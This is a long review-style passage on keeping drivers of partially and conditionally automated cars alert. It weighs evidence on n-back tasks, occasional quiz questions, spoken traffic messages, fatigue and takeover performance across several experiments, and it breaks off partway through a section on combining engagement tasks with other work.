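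Understanding a traffic situation also depends on knowing what the automation will do. Before the first run and after each one, participants used sticky notes and arrows to map how they thought automated driving worked. The average map grew from about 8 ideas to 11, and from about 11 links between them to 17, but participants were adding detail to what they already believed, and nobody rethought their map completely. The automation never failed, so the runs gave them no reason to correct a mistake. A 2-back would not correct mistaken beliefs about the automation, nor would it have corrected the Volvo drivers' misplaced trust.

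### No added task, or a moderate one?

Heikoop and colleagues draw two practical conclusions that seem to contradict each other. They write that drivers maintain situation awareness best with no added task, and warn policymakers that recommending a verbal task or discouraging visual ones is not enough. Shortly afterwards, they suggest asking drivers to take on at least some mental demand, for example at the level of the optional 2-back, to keep them more aware.

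Both could be true if the parts of situation awareness respond differently to mental load. Perhaps drivers perceive the most with no added task, but understand and anticipate better with a moderate one. The researchers argue roughly this. When people talk about looking and driving, they show that they perceive the road, which might be enough to leave a platoon in calm conditions but not to handle an emergency. On the optional run, people talked about guessing and remembering as well as looking and driving, which the researchers take as a sign of balance between the levels of awareness.

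The guessing and remembering were probably about the letters. "Remember" appears in the published word lists only for the two runs with a 2-back, and it was more common when the task was compulsory. Remembering which consonant came half a minute ago does not help a driver understand the traffic. "Coming", "probably" and "wonder" are more likely to be words that people use when they anticipate something, though they aren't very precise measures either. All three were most common with no added task, both in number and as a share of the counted words. "Happen" is an exception, with a slightly larger share on the optional run (2.4% against 2.1%), but that difference is a weak basis for a recommendation.

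Earlier studies that Heikoop and colleagues cite also count against the second conclusion. Rogers and colleagues found that listening to a navigation system impaired manual drivers' understanding and anticipation, while a visual task impaired their perception as well. Ma and Kaber found that using a mobile phone while driving with adaptive cruise control impaired anticipation. If a mental task mainly impairs understanding and anticipation, a moderate amount of it seems unlikely to protect them.

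Every traffic word in the table was most common with no added task. This counts against the argument that the optional 2-back helps by keeping load moderate, because at least some signs of awareness should then have been strongest on the optional run. Making the 2-back optional seems to have made it less harmful without producing a clear benefit. A fairer test would include a silent run with nothing to do, and a hazard near the end of each run that the driver could avoid. Until someone runs that test, the first conclusion is better supported, although the evidence for it concerns what drivers were thinking about and not whether they would have braked.

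Heikoop goes further in the thesis and calls the supervising role of a driver in a platoon "misplaced". From its three experiments, he concludes that drivers can stay fairly, but not perfectly, vigilant for 30 to 40 minutes, and that any mental task unrelated to driving interferes with their awareness. He prefers full automation, with no responsibility left to the driver. In the meantime, he recommends interactive displays that keep the driver involved, such as a quiz.

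## Do short, occasional questions work better than a continuous task?

The quiz that Heikoop recommends resembles the lighter tasks that helped drivers in the studies by Drory, Gershon, and Atchley and Chan, but those drivers were driving manually. Mishler and Chen gave occasional questions to people monitoring partial automation and measured whether those people noticed hazards.

### Eight questions in 45 minutes

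Mishler and Chen had 117 students with driving licences watch a 45-minute video of a simulated Level 2 drive and told them they were helping to train an automated vehicle. A car came the other way every two seconds. Of these 1,350 cars, 68 crossed the centre line, and the students had five seconds to press the space bar each time.

One group had no secondary task. A second group heard eight recorded general-knowledge questions at unpredictable moments and answered yes or no aloud. These were very easy, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group heard eight questions about the road scene, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles an hour, and had to look to the right side of the road for the answer. No question came at the same time as a hazard.

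| | No questions | General questions | Road questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 94.53% | 97.97% | 94.54% |
| Hazards missed per drive (of 68) | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Criterion (B″D) | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.069 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 8.40 | 7.41 | 8.35 |

B″D measures criterion on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more reluctance to respond. The group with general questions missed over 60% fewer hazards than the group with no questions. It was also better at telling hazards from harmless cars and more willing to respond. The advantage grew during the drive. Detection fell in every group between the first quarter and the second, then fell again in the third for the students with road questions or none, but not for those with general questions. This is a large effect for eight short questions that probably took less than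 a minute altogether.

The questions did not reliably speed up reactions. Averaged over all the students, reaction times rose from 1,028 milliseconds in the first quarter to 1,114 in the last. A car going 65 miles an hour travels about two and a half metres in that extra time. All three groups also became less engaged and more distressed, with no reliable difference between them, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly either. The students who answered general questions noticed more hazards but did not feel noticeably more engaged. Mishler and Chen suspect that people can't observe their own engagement well enough to report it.

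A dangerous car appeared about every 35 seconds, far more often than on a real road. Responding to these cars may have kept the students more alert than a driver who has seen nothing go wrong for hours. All the hazards were of one kind, and the students could not steer or brake. The experiment is good evidence that a few easy questions can help people monitor when hazards are frequent, but it doesn't show how much they would help on an empty highway.

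A real car also could not guarantee that its questions would never coincide with a hazard, but this limitation is probably less serious than it looks. If each question and answer took five seconds, the eight questions would take up 40 seconds, or about 1.5% of the drive. If hazards came at random, about one in 68 would then arrive during a question, whereas with a continuous 2-back every hazard arrives during the task. A driver who missed every hazard that arrived during a question would miss about one per drive, compared with the 2.3 misses that the questions prevented.

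### Why questions about the road did not help

Neither main account predicted these results. If the underload account were right, both kinds of question should have helped, especially the road questions, which were more engaging. The overload account implies that both should have done harm, and that the road questions should have done more because the students had to look around to answer them.

Mishler and Chen propose that both kinds of question made the students more alert, but that the road questions also used sight, which the students needed for monitoring. In their account, this interference cancelled out the benefit of the road questions, while the general questions kept the benefit because they needed only hearing and speech. This agrees with Wickens's model, but the explanation came after the results, and a benefit and an interference of unknown size could explain almost any outcome.

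The questions also never coincided with a hazard, so students did not miss one while looking right for a speed limit sign to answer a question. Any harm must have lasted beyond the question. Perhaps students who expected more questions about signs kept glancing to the right between them, away from the lane where the hazards appeared. If so, the problem was the location of the signs, and questions about oncoming traffic might have helped.

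Another explanation comes from Ariga and Lleras's *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*. They propose that people gradually lose hold of a goal if they keep it active for too long, and that briefly switching to something else prevents this. Their participants held digits in memory while doing a visual vigilance task. Detection declined steeply when people recalled the digits only at the end, but not when they switched to the digits for a moment during the watch. On this theory, a question about January helps because it has nothing to do with the road, while a question about the speed limit may be too similar to monitoring to count as a break. Helton and Russell dispute the finding about breaks. Mishler and Chen's experiment also can't separate this explanation from their own, because the two kinds of question differed both in subject and in where the students had to look.

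### Attention that stays constant but drifts away

Mishler and Chen conclude that resource depletion and disengagement both contribute to the vigilance decrement, because sensitivity fell and the criterion rose during the drive across all the groups. Many researchers interpret a fall in sensitivity as depletion and a rise in the criterion as disengagement, since people who are losing interest respond less to everything.

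The evidence for a change in criterion is stronger than the evidence for a change in sensitivity. General questions clearly slowed the rise in criterion, but the groups did not differ significantly in how fast sensitivity fell. Sensitivity is also hard to measure when people make few false alarms, and the average false-alarm rate here was only 2 to 3.5%. If people make almost no false alarms to begin with, growing reluctance to respond can lower only their hits, so their calculated sensitivity falls even if their ability to detect signals has not changed.

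Thomson, Besner and Smilek made an argument of this kind in 2016, and Fraulini (2017) responded to it in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews newer experiments that separate reluctance to respond from complete lapses of attention. One of these experiments found that sensitivity also fell, but later ones found reliable changes only in reluctance and lapses. Mishler and Chen themselves advise caution with these measures.

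To explain how depletion and disengagement might work together, they draw on a theory from Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. Resource-control theory, as Hemmerich and colleagues set it out, has three premises:

1. The amount of attention a person has stays constant during a task.
2. The mind wanders by default, and wandering uses attention.
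3. Keeping attention on the task takes executive control, the ability to hold thoughts and actions to a goal, and people exert less of it as time passes.

To use invented numbers again, suppose a driver always has 100 units of attention and needs 70 to watch the road well. At first, executive control keeps 80 units on the road and leaves 20 for daydreams. After half an hour, only 60 are on the road and 40 go to daydreams, so the driver begins to miss hazards. A short question might interrupt the daydream and bring the road's share back to 80. A continuous 2-back that takes 40 units would leave only 60 for the road, even if it stopped the daydreaming completely.

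The theory can therefore explain why a question might help when a continuous memory task does not. It can also explain Greenlee's result that people miss more when monitoring is harder, because a harder task needs a larger share of the same 100 units. However, it doesn't combine depletion and disengagement as Mishler and Chen's conclusion implies, because Thomson and his colleagues deny that attention runs out. They attribute the apparent depletion to attention shifting to daydreams.

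The theory has had few tests. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, analysed results from 617 people who did a 33-minute computer task. On most trials, people reported which way a central arrow pointed and ignored the arrows beside it. Sometimes the central arrow was a little too high or too low, and people had to report that instead. The researchers measured executive control by how much worse people did when the other arrows pointed the opposite way.

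Executive control declined over the session, as the theory predicts, and people whose control declined more also had a larger drop in hits. But the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. Those whose control did not decline still detected fewer of the displaced arrows over time. The measure of change in control was unreliable, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is, but Luna and colleagues conclude that other causes must be involved, possibly including motivation.

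They did not measure mind wandering. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, which used a short online test, found that people's minds wandered more and their accuracy fell as the test went on. Daydreams may have caused the errors, or people who had already given up on the test may have started to daydream. Either way, resource-control theory is a plausible explanation of why short questions might help, but it is far from established.

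### Asking only when attention lapses

Mishler and Chen's questions came at random, so some of them must have reached students who were already paying attention. A car that could recognise inattention could save its questions for when the driver needed them. Mark St. John and Matthew Risser tested such a system in an experiment published in 2009. Kobus, St. John and Risser describe the system in *A real-time closed-loop system for predicting and counteracting lapses of attention* (2008), their final report to the US Army's research office. The system monitored people's eyes, head movements and brain activity during a 40-minute vigilance task, and gave them a demanding secondary task when it detected inattention. Another group got the secondary task at random times.

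The group that got the task in response to inattention missed 17% fewer targets than the other group. Both groups still missed more targets as the session went on. Since both groups got the secondary task, the 17% difference measures the benefit of good timing rather than of the task itself.

Their 2007 experiment did include sessions without an added task. People spent 45 minutes watching a screen for a truck symbol slightly larger than the others, once without interruptions and once with an interruption each time they missed a target. Some heard a ringtone, while others heard three or four digits and had to rearrange them in their heads. All three interruptions reduced misses by about 30%.

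The digits worked no better than the ringtone, although the researchers had expected mental work to rouse people more. This counts against the idea that the benefit of an engagement task comes from thinking. The interruptions may also have worked as feedback. Each one followed a miss, so an alert participant could have learned from it that a target had just gone by. A car can't give its driver this kind of feedback, because it would have to detect the hazard itself to detect that the driver had missed it.

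People preferred the digits to the ringtone, which they rated as more frustrating and less appropriate. But working on the digits interfered with detecting targets that appeared at the same time. Kobus and colleagues also report that the people who declined most without an interruption gained most from having one. Some of that gain would be expected anyway, since people who do unusually badly in one session tend to do better in another.

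Two kinds of interruption that were not triggered by detected inattention failed to produce the same benefit. In *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011), 16 people monitored two simulated video feeds of street junctions for 45 minutes, looking for 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour. Eight were interrupted by an alarm and eight by a mental task, on a partly random schedule. Neither interruption improved detection or reduced workload compared with a session without interruptions. With only eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

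Carretta and French (2012), in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, tried again with a schedule that resembled the timing of St. John and Risser's system, and again the mental task made no difference. They conclude that the remedy may not be robust, especially when it does not respond to signs of inattention. But the watching task had also changed. In the 2011 version, a target appeared only once every two and a half minutes and usually stayed in view for about 11 seconds, whereas the truck symbols appeared for less than half a second. People rated the workload of watching the junctions at about 34 out of 100. Watching the junctions was therefore more like supervising a car on a quiet road than Mishler and Chen's task was, and on the underload account an added task should have had a good chance of helping.

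Mishler and Chen's result shows that questions can help without detecting inattention, at least in a busy task. Detecting it might make the questions more effective, but this is difficult. In the first year of the army project, the four best measures together accounted for 42% of the variation in how many targets people missed. A system based on them would sometimes interrupt attentive people and overlook inattentive ones. One of the measures was how much people nodded, and nodding may come too late to be a useful sign in a car.

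A system that detects inattention could also respond by changing the job. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Keeping an eagle eye on automation* describes a European project that recorded air traffic controllers' brain activity and adjusted the automation when their vigilance fell. This adjustment gives the controller something useful to do.

### Spoken messages about traffic

A car can also interrupt its driver with information the driver needs. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) tested whether such messages would keep drivers alert between messages. The simulated car was at Level 1, although their title refers to partially automated driving. The car controlled the speed while the driver steered, so participants had more to do than a Level 2 supervisor.

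Thirty-nine people completed two drives on a nearly empty motorway, taking about 90 minutes in all. On each drive they passed 50 electronic signs. Four of the five messages used required no action, while the fifth warned of works 100 metres ahead in their lane and required them to take full control. The messages appeared only as text on one drive, while on the other a voice also read each one aloud, starting before the text was legible and taking about two seconds. Twenty people did the text-only drive first, and 19 did the drive with the voice first.

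The voice helped with the signs. With it, drivers were better at picking out the critical message (d′ of 3.80 against 3.54) and responded 158 metres before the sign instead of 67. That is about three seconds earlier at the speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour. Some of this advantage was inevitable, because the voice gave drivers the message before they could read it.

The researchers measured alertness by how drivers responded to the brake lights of the car in front. Drivers had to ignore the lights when they flashed for half a second, and brake when they stayed on as the car slowed. Accuracy was almost perfect on both drives, and the voice had no direct effect on how accurately or quickly drivers responded. Those who had the voice on their first drive braked sooner on both drives, after an average of 1.8 seconds compared with 2.15 for the others.

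Pi-Ruano and colleagues argue that the voice made this group more alert and that the effect lasted into their second drive. The other group did not speed up when they got the voice, and the researchers suggest that tiredness cancelled the benefit. But perhaps one group just had faster drivers, since the two groups already differed before driving on a questionnaire about their tendency to mind-wander.

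The brain recordings, from 31 of the participants, are a little more favourable. Alpha power, a sign of reduced alertness, rose from the first drive to the second among those who began with text only, but stayed about level among those who began with the voice. Nobody made both drives without the voice, so the experiment can't show how much alpha power would have risen in the second group without it. People reported about the same amount of mind wandering on both drives. The study supports reading signs aloud, but it is weak evidence that this keeps drivers attentive to other things.

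A conversation can also direct the driver's attention to the road. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people ride in a conditionally automated car on a test track while a conversational agent based on a language model checked in with them and drew their attention to their surroundings. The researchers report that the agent helped with vigilance. Their evidence comes from video of the drivers, sleepiness ratings and interviews, which measure wakefulness better than the ability to notice a hazard.

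### What separates these tasks from an n-back

The tasks differ in how often they come, how long they last, which senses they use and how much the driver has to remember.

| Task | How often | How long each time | Senses | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heikoop's 2-back | Every 15 seconds | Continuous | Hearing | Two letters at all times |
| General questions | Every five or six minutes | A few seconds | Hearing | Nothing to keep afterwards |
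| Road questions | Every five or six minutes | A few seconds | Hearing and sight | Nothing to keep afterwards |
| Rearranging digits | After a miss | Brief | Hearing | Three or four digits until done |
| Spoken traffic messages | About once a minute | Two seconds | Hearing and sight | Which message needs action |

Researchers have tested some of these differences directly. Mishler and Chen compared visual questions with nonvisual ones of the same frequency and length, and found that only the nonvisual ones helped. St. John and Risser compared good timing with random timing, and in their earlier experiment compared a ringtone with mental work.

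None of these experiments gave some monitors occasional questions and others a continuous 2-back. The case for occasional questions over an n-back therefore rests on comparing separate studies, mainly those by Mishler and Chen and by Heikoop and colleagues. Those two studies differ in frequency, duration and memory load. Their measures also differ, as Mishler and Chen counted missed hazards and Heikoop's team analysed what people talked about.

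In the digit experiment, rearranging four digits demanded a lot of working memory, as a 2-back does, but it reduced misses overall and hurt performance only when a target appeared during the task. This suggests that duration, more than memory load, is the main problem with an n-back. If so, a few 20-second bursts of 2-back might do no worse than a quiz, though a ringtone might work as well as either.

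## Does a driver kept busy take over control better?

After noticing a hazard, a driver still has to take the wheel and steer or brake well enough to avoid it. Researchers have mostly studied this step with conditional automation (Level 3), in which the car asks the driver to take over. In many experiments, some drivers did an n-back task, answered quiz questions or held a conversation before the request came.

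### Awake, aware and able to take over

Staying awake, knowing the situation and taking over well are different outcomes, and a task can improve one while harming another. Some of Volvo's test drivers were looking at an obstacle and still hit it, because they trusted the car to avoid it. A drowsy driver may cope with an easy takeover if a loud alarm gives enough notice.

*Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance and task modality* (Coyne, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 studies and found that drivers in conditionally automated cars were more physically aroused when they had something else to do. Their hearts beat faster and less variably, and their skin conducted electricity better, a sign of sweating. According to the review, these tasks can also reduce situation awareness and take up attention. The evidence was mixed on whether visual or manual tasks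 have a particular effect on arousal, so the review gives designers little help in choosing a task.

In his doctoral thesis, *Merging psychology and technology*, which includes such a review, Coyne (2025) takes the result as support for using secondary tasks to raise drivers' physiological activity. That is reasonable for arousal, but a faster heartbeat may only mean that the driver is working hard on the secondary task. It doesn't show that any of the effort goes into watching the road.

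*Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) suggests that a harder memory task can reduce awareness. In the experiment, 102 drivers did a visual n-back on a tablet in the centre console. When the memory load was high, their gaze covered a narrower area and they spent less time looking at the road. The tablet probably caused part of this, since each item appeared for only half a second and drivers had to look down to see it. Heikoop and colleagues found no reliable narrowing of gaze with a spoken 2-back.

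### Fifty minutes with nothing to do

Drowsiness tended to increase with the length of the automated drive and the level of automation, according to *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 studies. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2024) draw a similar conclusion about Level 3 automation from brain activity recorded on a test track.

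Whether an n-back prevents this is less certain. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, compared manual driving, an automated drive with an n-back, and a 50-minute automated drive with no added task. Drivers were significantly more fatigued after the 50 minutes than at baseline or while doing a task. Eighty percent showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

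This difference can be credited to the n-back only if the two automated drives were equally long and half the drivers did the n-back drive first. Fatigue builds up with time, so a driver ten minutes into an n-back would feel fresher than one at the end of a 50-minute drive even if the n-back did nothing. Drivers are also already tired when they start a drive at the end of a session.

As the drivers tired, their heartbeat became slower and more variable, they blinked more, and the share of their brain activity in the beta band fell. These signs support the drivers' own reports that they were tired, although in *Mind the road* beta activity was higher during monitoring. Coyne and colleagues also examined takeovers, but they emphasise their findings on fatigue and its bodily signs, so the experiment supports an n-back mainly as a possible way to keep drivers awake.

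Another part of Coyne's thesis used machine learning to track fatigue during a long automated drive and found that it peaked repeatedly, with brief recoveries in between. An experiment with a single takeover at the end may test a driver at a peak or during a recovery, so the result depends partly on chance. The pattern also suggests that drivers need more help at some times than at others, whereas a continuous n-back imposes the same load throughout.

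### Takeovers after a few minutes

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of a 2-back in *When Context Dominates*. They had 38 people ride in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed, then asked them aloud to take control. Before the request, drivers did a spoken 2-back, had a conversation or had no added task. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed or stopped car blocking the left lane. Each driver experienced all six combinations of task and hazard.

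The researchers timed each takeover from the driver's first use of the brake, accelerator or steering wheel until the hazard was no longer in the way. Drivers rated their workload after each takeover. The table gives the averages estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

| | No task | Conversation | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover duration, pedestrian | 15.1 s | 14.6 s | 15.1 s |
| Takeover duration, crashed car | 8.6 s | 7.7 s | 9.0 s |
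| Mental demand (pedestrian) | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Effort (pedestrian) | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Frustration (pedestrian) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Own performance (pedestrian) | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

With the pedestrian, the 2-back changed the duration by about 0.05 seconds (p = 0.965). The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, so the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect. Which hazard drivers faced made a much bigger difference than the 2-back did. But the pedestrian always came before the crashed car, so drivers may have dealt with the car faster partly because they had just practised.

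The timing started with the driver's first action, so it left out the time between the request and that action. A 2-back seems most likely to cause a delay in that interval, while the driver stops thinking about letters and works out what is happening. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same 38 drivers, reports from a preliminary analysis that this response time did differ between tasks. The duration result therefore shows that drivers completed the manoeuvre about equally fast once they had begun, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the 2-back on the takeover.

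More surprisingly, drivers rated the 2-back drives as significantly less mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating than the drives with no added task, and thought they had performed better in them. In Heikoop's experiment, by contrast, a compulsory 2-back was the most demanding condition.

Azimi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that watching the automation without a task is itself demanding, because the driver has to stay ready for something rare and unpredictable. On this view, the 2-back gave drivers a definite focus and relieved the strain of waiting. They present this as support for the underload account, but the idea that watching is hard work is also a main point of the overload account.

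Their other explanation is that drivers expected a takeover, so they neglected the 2-back and watched the road. This could explain why the 2-back did not slow their manoeuvres. It explains the ratings less well, because a driver who ignores the letters to watch the road is doing much the same as a driver with no task, and should rate the demand about the same. Scores on the 2-back could help check this explanation, since drivers who neglected the letters should have missed many of them. A simpler possibility is that people rated the whole episode after taking over, and driving felt easy compared with the 2-back they had just stopped.

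Azimi and colleagues argue that bodily measures agree with the ratings. In the pedestrian scenario, drivers had about two bursts of sweating with the 2-back and about five with no task. However, bursts per minute, burst size and the general level of skin conductance did not differ significantly. A shorter recording would produce fewer bursts even if arousal were the same. The brain recordings were also mixed. Compared with no task in the pedestrian scenario, the signal of brain activity was lower with the 2-back only in the crashed-car scenario, and with conversation only in the pedestrian scenario.

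None of this evidence comes from a long period of monitoring. In the example recording that Hakiminejad and colleagues publish, each spell of 2-back lasts about a minute, and the whole laboratory visit took about an hour. Drivers had little time to develop passive fatigue, and after the first few takeovers they must have known that another was coming, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a 2-back can restore lost alertness.

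Harder versions of the n-back seem to impair control after short drives. Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance*, analysed data from 38 people who did a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back for two minutes in an automated car. The numbers appeared on a phone mounted on the windscreen, and drivers answered aloud. The car then counted down ten seconds before handing over control.

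On the motorway, drivers took longer to settle into a steady lane position after a harder n-back, up to 22 seconds, or almost 700 metres at 70 miles an hour. Their heart rate, however, settled sooner after the harder task, taking 16 seconds after the 2-back and 23 after the 0-back. Heart rate would therefore be a misleading guide to how soon these drivers had the car under steady control.

The settling times are approximate. Melnicuk and colleagues looked for the moment when a straight line best fitted the changes since the takeover. This estimates when a trend levelled off, not whether the driving was safe. Everyone did some form of n-back, although the 0-back only involved reading out the number on the screen. The experiment is evidence that a 2-back is worse than an easier task, but it doesn't compare either with doing nothing.

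### Memory, counting and directions

The kind of mental work may matter as well as the amount. In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, Wang, Shi and colleagues had 42 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car do memory, calculation and spatial reasoning tasks, and compared these with a condition with no task. The memory tasks were a 0-back, 1-back and 2-back. For calculation, drivers counted backwards from 3,000 in threes or fives. For spatial reasoning, they listened to a description of a route and worked out which way a person would be facing at the end.

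Each driver took over 21 times, with ten seconds' warning, to leave the motorway, get around an accident or slow down for fog. The researchers measured how long drivers took to switch off the automation after each request. They compared these times with drivers' workload ratings rather than with how hard the tasks were meant to be, because the same 2-back can be easy for one person and hard for another.

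Drivers who rated their load higher generally took over more slowly. At a given level of load, all three kinds of task were associated with slower takeovers than having no task. Each extra point of load, on a scale from 1 to 21, added 0.07 seconds more to the delay with counting than with the memory tasks. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about two metres in that time. If the relationship holds over ten points, the difference grows to about 21 metres.

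This supports using an n-back rather than mental arithmetic, but not using an n-back rather than no task. Drivers also gave their ratings after each takeover, so some of the relationship may exist because struggling to take over led them to give higher ratings. Counterbalancing the order of the tasks does not solve this problem.

After taking over, drivers with a higher rated load drove slightly more slowly and made gentler sideways movements. Wang and colleagues suggest these drivers were compensating for having less attention to spare. The kind of task had little effect on this part of the takeover, probably because drivers had stopped doing the task by then.

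Each stretch of road was seven kilometres long, or a little under four minutes at the speed limit. *Efficient Mixture-of-Expert for Video-based Driver State and Physiological Multi-task Estimation* (2024), a paper on software for estimating drivers' mental state, apparently uses the same experiment and treats the drives with no task as a baseline of underload. Four minutes with no task may be undemanding, but they are not very comparable to an hour on an empty motorway. The drivers spent about an hour and a half in automated driving over the whole session, but a takeover interrupted it after every stretch.

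### Takeovers after a long drive

A task has more opportunity to help on a long drive. In *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving*, Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler (2019) had 73 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car for 50 minutes. One group played a quiz meant to keep them active, and the other did a monotonous monitoring task. When they then had to take control, the group with the monotonous task did so less well.

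Both tasks used a touchscreen. The quiz players began braking sooner than the other group for a crashed vehicle in their lane, according to the summary in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), but they did not feel less sleepy. Drory's truck drivers also performed better without feeling less tired.

Nobody rode without a task, so the comparison cannot show whether the quiz helped or the monotonous task did harm. It is also unclear which of the two an n-back resembles more. An n-back is mentally demanding, as a quiz can be, but after 50 minutes of letters it may be as monotonous as watching for a signal. If interest keeps drivers ready, a more varied task would be a better choice.

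Another experiment from the Technical University of Munich, *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), used a 60-minute drive. One condition encouraged fatigue, and the other encouraged drivers to stay alert with activities they chose themselves. In the fatigue condition, 25% of participants fell asleep or showed strong signs of fatigue for a time. Yet takeover performance at the end of the drive was no worse in that condition than in the other.

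The timing may explain part of this result. Most of the sleepy spells came after 20 to 40 minutes, while the takeover came after 60, so some drivers had probably recovered by then. The other 75% never became severely fatigued, and averaging their takeovers with the rest would hide a problem among the drivers who did. The result therefore doesn't show that a driver who is asleep can take over as well as one who is awake.

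The largest long-drive experiment, the 2023 one on secondary media, had 180 students aged 18 to 30. A third of them drove manually, a third steered while the car controlled its speed, and a third sat in a fully automated car. In each group, 20 people played a spoken trivia game, 20 talked on a hands-free phone and 20 had no added task. The game and the phone calls filled two ten-minute periods, the second ending 40 minutes into the drive. From then on, everyone drove manually. Two minutes later, a van appeared at the roadside without warning and, after three seconds, pulled out in front of them.

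The trivia game and the phone calls made people less tired and helped those who were steering keep a steadier position in the lane. Automation slowed braking for the van, and neither task made anyone brake faster. Three of the 60 manual drivers never braked, compared with 10 of those with automatic speed control and 13 of those in the fully automated car. Some may have tried to swerve instead, but 118 of the 180 drivers hit the van, with similar numbers in every group.

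Drivers' own feelings again predicted their steering better than their emergency responses. Those who reported more tiredness kept a less steady position in the lane but did not brake later. *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, similarly finds that fatigue mainly harms the quality of control and has less effect on how soon drivers respond. Researchers who measure only the time to the first response could therefore miss the harm fatigue does and some of the benefit of relieving it.

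In an earlier experiment by Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby, which the 2023 paper describes, however, texting or talking during the automated part of the drive prevented the usual slowing of braking after the takeover. In another experiment, a phone conversation immediately after the takeover had no effect on braking. The researchers conclude from the 2023 result that the benefit to alertness is fragile and depends on how the extra work is presented to the driver. Relying on such a benefit in a car would be risky.

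### What a warning changes

These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they give drivers quite different problems.

| Experiment | Before the takeover | Warning | Effect of the added task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azimi and colleagues | About a minute of 2-back | Spoken request | No clear change in the duration of the manoeuvre |
| Melnicuk and colleagues | 2.5 minutes | Ten-second countdown | Lane position settled later after a harder n-back |
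| Wang and colleagues | About 4 minutes | Ten seconds | Slower takeover at higher load |
| Jarosch and colleagues | 50 minutes | Level 3 takeover | Quiz better than a monotonous task |
| *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* | 60 minutes | Level 3 takeover | No difference |
| *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* | 40 minutes, then 2 minutes of manual driving | None for the van | Less tiredness, no faster braking |

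Most drivers are still alert after only a few minutes, so a task has little fatigue to relieve, but it can still delay the takeover or make it less steady. After 50 minutes drivers are more tired, and an interesting task is more likely to help. The length of the drive can't explain all the differences in results, though, because the two Munich experiments lasted almost equally long and had different results.

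Whether the driver gets a warning matters at least as much as whether they are kept busy. If an alarm announces the hazard, the driver doesn't have to detect it. With ten seconds' notice, they can stop the n-back, look around and work out what to do. Without an alarm, they have to notice the hazard while still doing the task.

A rough formula separates the steps:

chance of avoiding the hazard = chance of being awake × chance of noticing it if awake × chance of acting in time if it is noticed

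Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 2-back task raises the chance that a driver is awake from 90% to 99% but lowers the chance that an awake driver notices an unannounced hazard from 80% to 65%. Suppose also that an alarm makes every awake driver notice the hazard but does not wake a sleeping one.

| | Awake | Notices | Acts in time | Avoids the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, no task | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% |
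| No alarm, 2-back | 99% | 65% | 95% | 61% |
| Alarm, no task | 90% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Alarm, 2-back | 99% | 100% | 95% | 94% |

The same 2-back helps a driver who has an alarm but harms one who doesn't. Even with an alarm, the benefit is easily lost. If the 2-back also lowers the chance of acting in time from 95% to 85%, the last figure falls to 84%, slightly worse than with no task. The slower takeovers in Wang's experiment suggest that the chance might fall to some degree. A loud alarm would also wake some sleeping drivers, so the 2-back would help less.

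The van in the 2023 experiment appeared without warning, so drivers had to notice it themselves. But they had finished the trivia game or phone call two minutes earlier and were already driving. The experiment therefore tested whether the alertness from a task lasts after the task ends, not whether people can notice a hazard during the task. A Level 2 driver would have to notice hazards during the task, which is harder, because the car might fail in the middle of a question or a series of letters.

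The driver's duties also differ. A quiz takes attention away from the driver's job at Level 2, which includes watching the traffic, but not at Level 3. Some experiments blur this distinction by telling participants to monitor something other than the traffic. In the 2023 experiment, people with automation watched for a red diamond on the screen to turn into a triangle, which happened about every ten minutes. They could catch every change while paying little attention to other vehicles.

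A Level 3 car can therefore run a quiz during the quiet part of a journey and stop it when it issues the takeover request, so the driver can concentrate on the road. A Level 2 car can't reliably stop the quiz in time, because some of the hazards that most need the driver's attention are ones the car has failed to detect.

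## Can an engagement task be combined with other work?

People who supervise automation often have other things to do. A driver may want to answer messages on a quiet motorway, and a remote operator may have to help one vehicle while another drives on. Most experiments on engagement tasks leave out such work, so they compare people who monitor and do an engagement task with people who only monitor. In practice, people may already have one extra task, and the engagement task would be a second.

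### Why something has to give way

The case against combining an n-back with other work has four steps:

1. An engagement task helps only while the monitor keeps it up.
2. Keeping up an n-back uses working memory the whole time.
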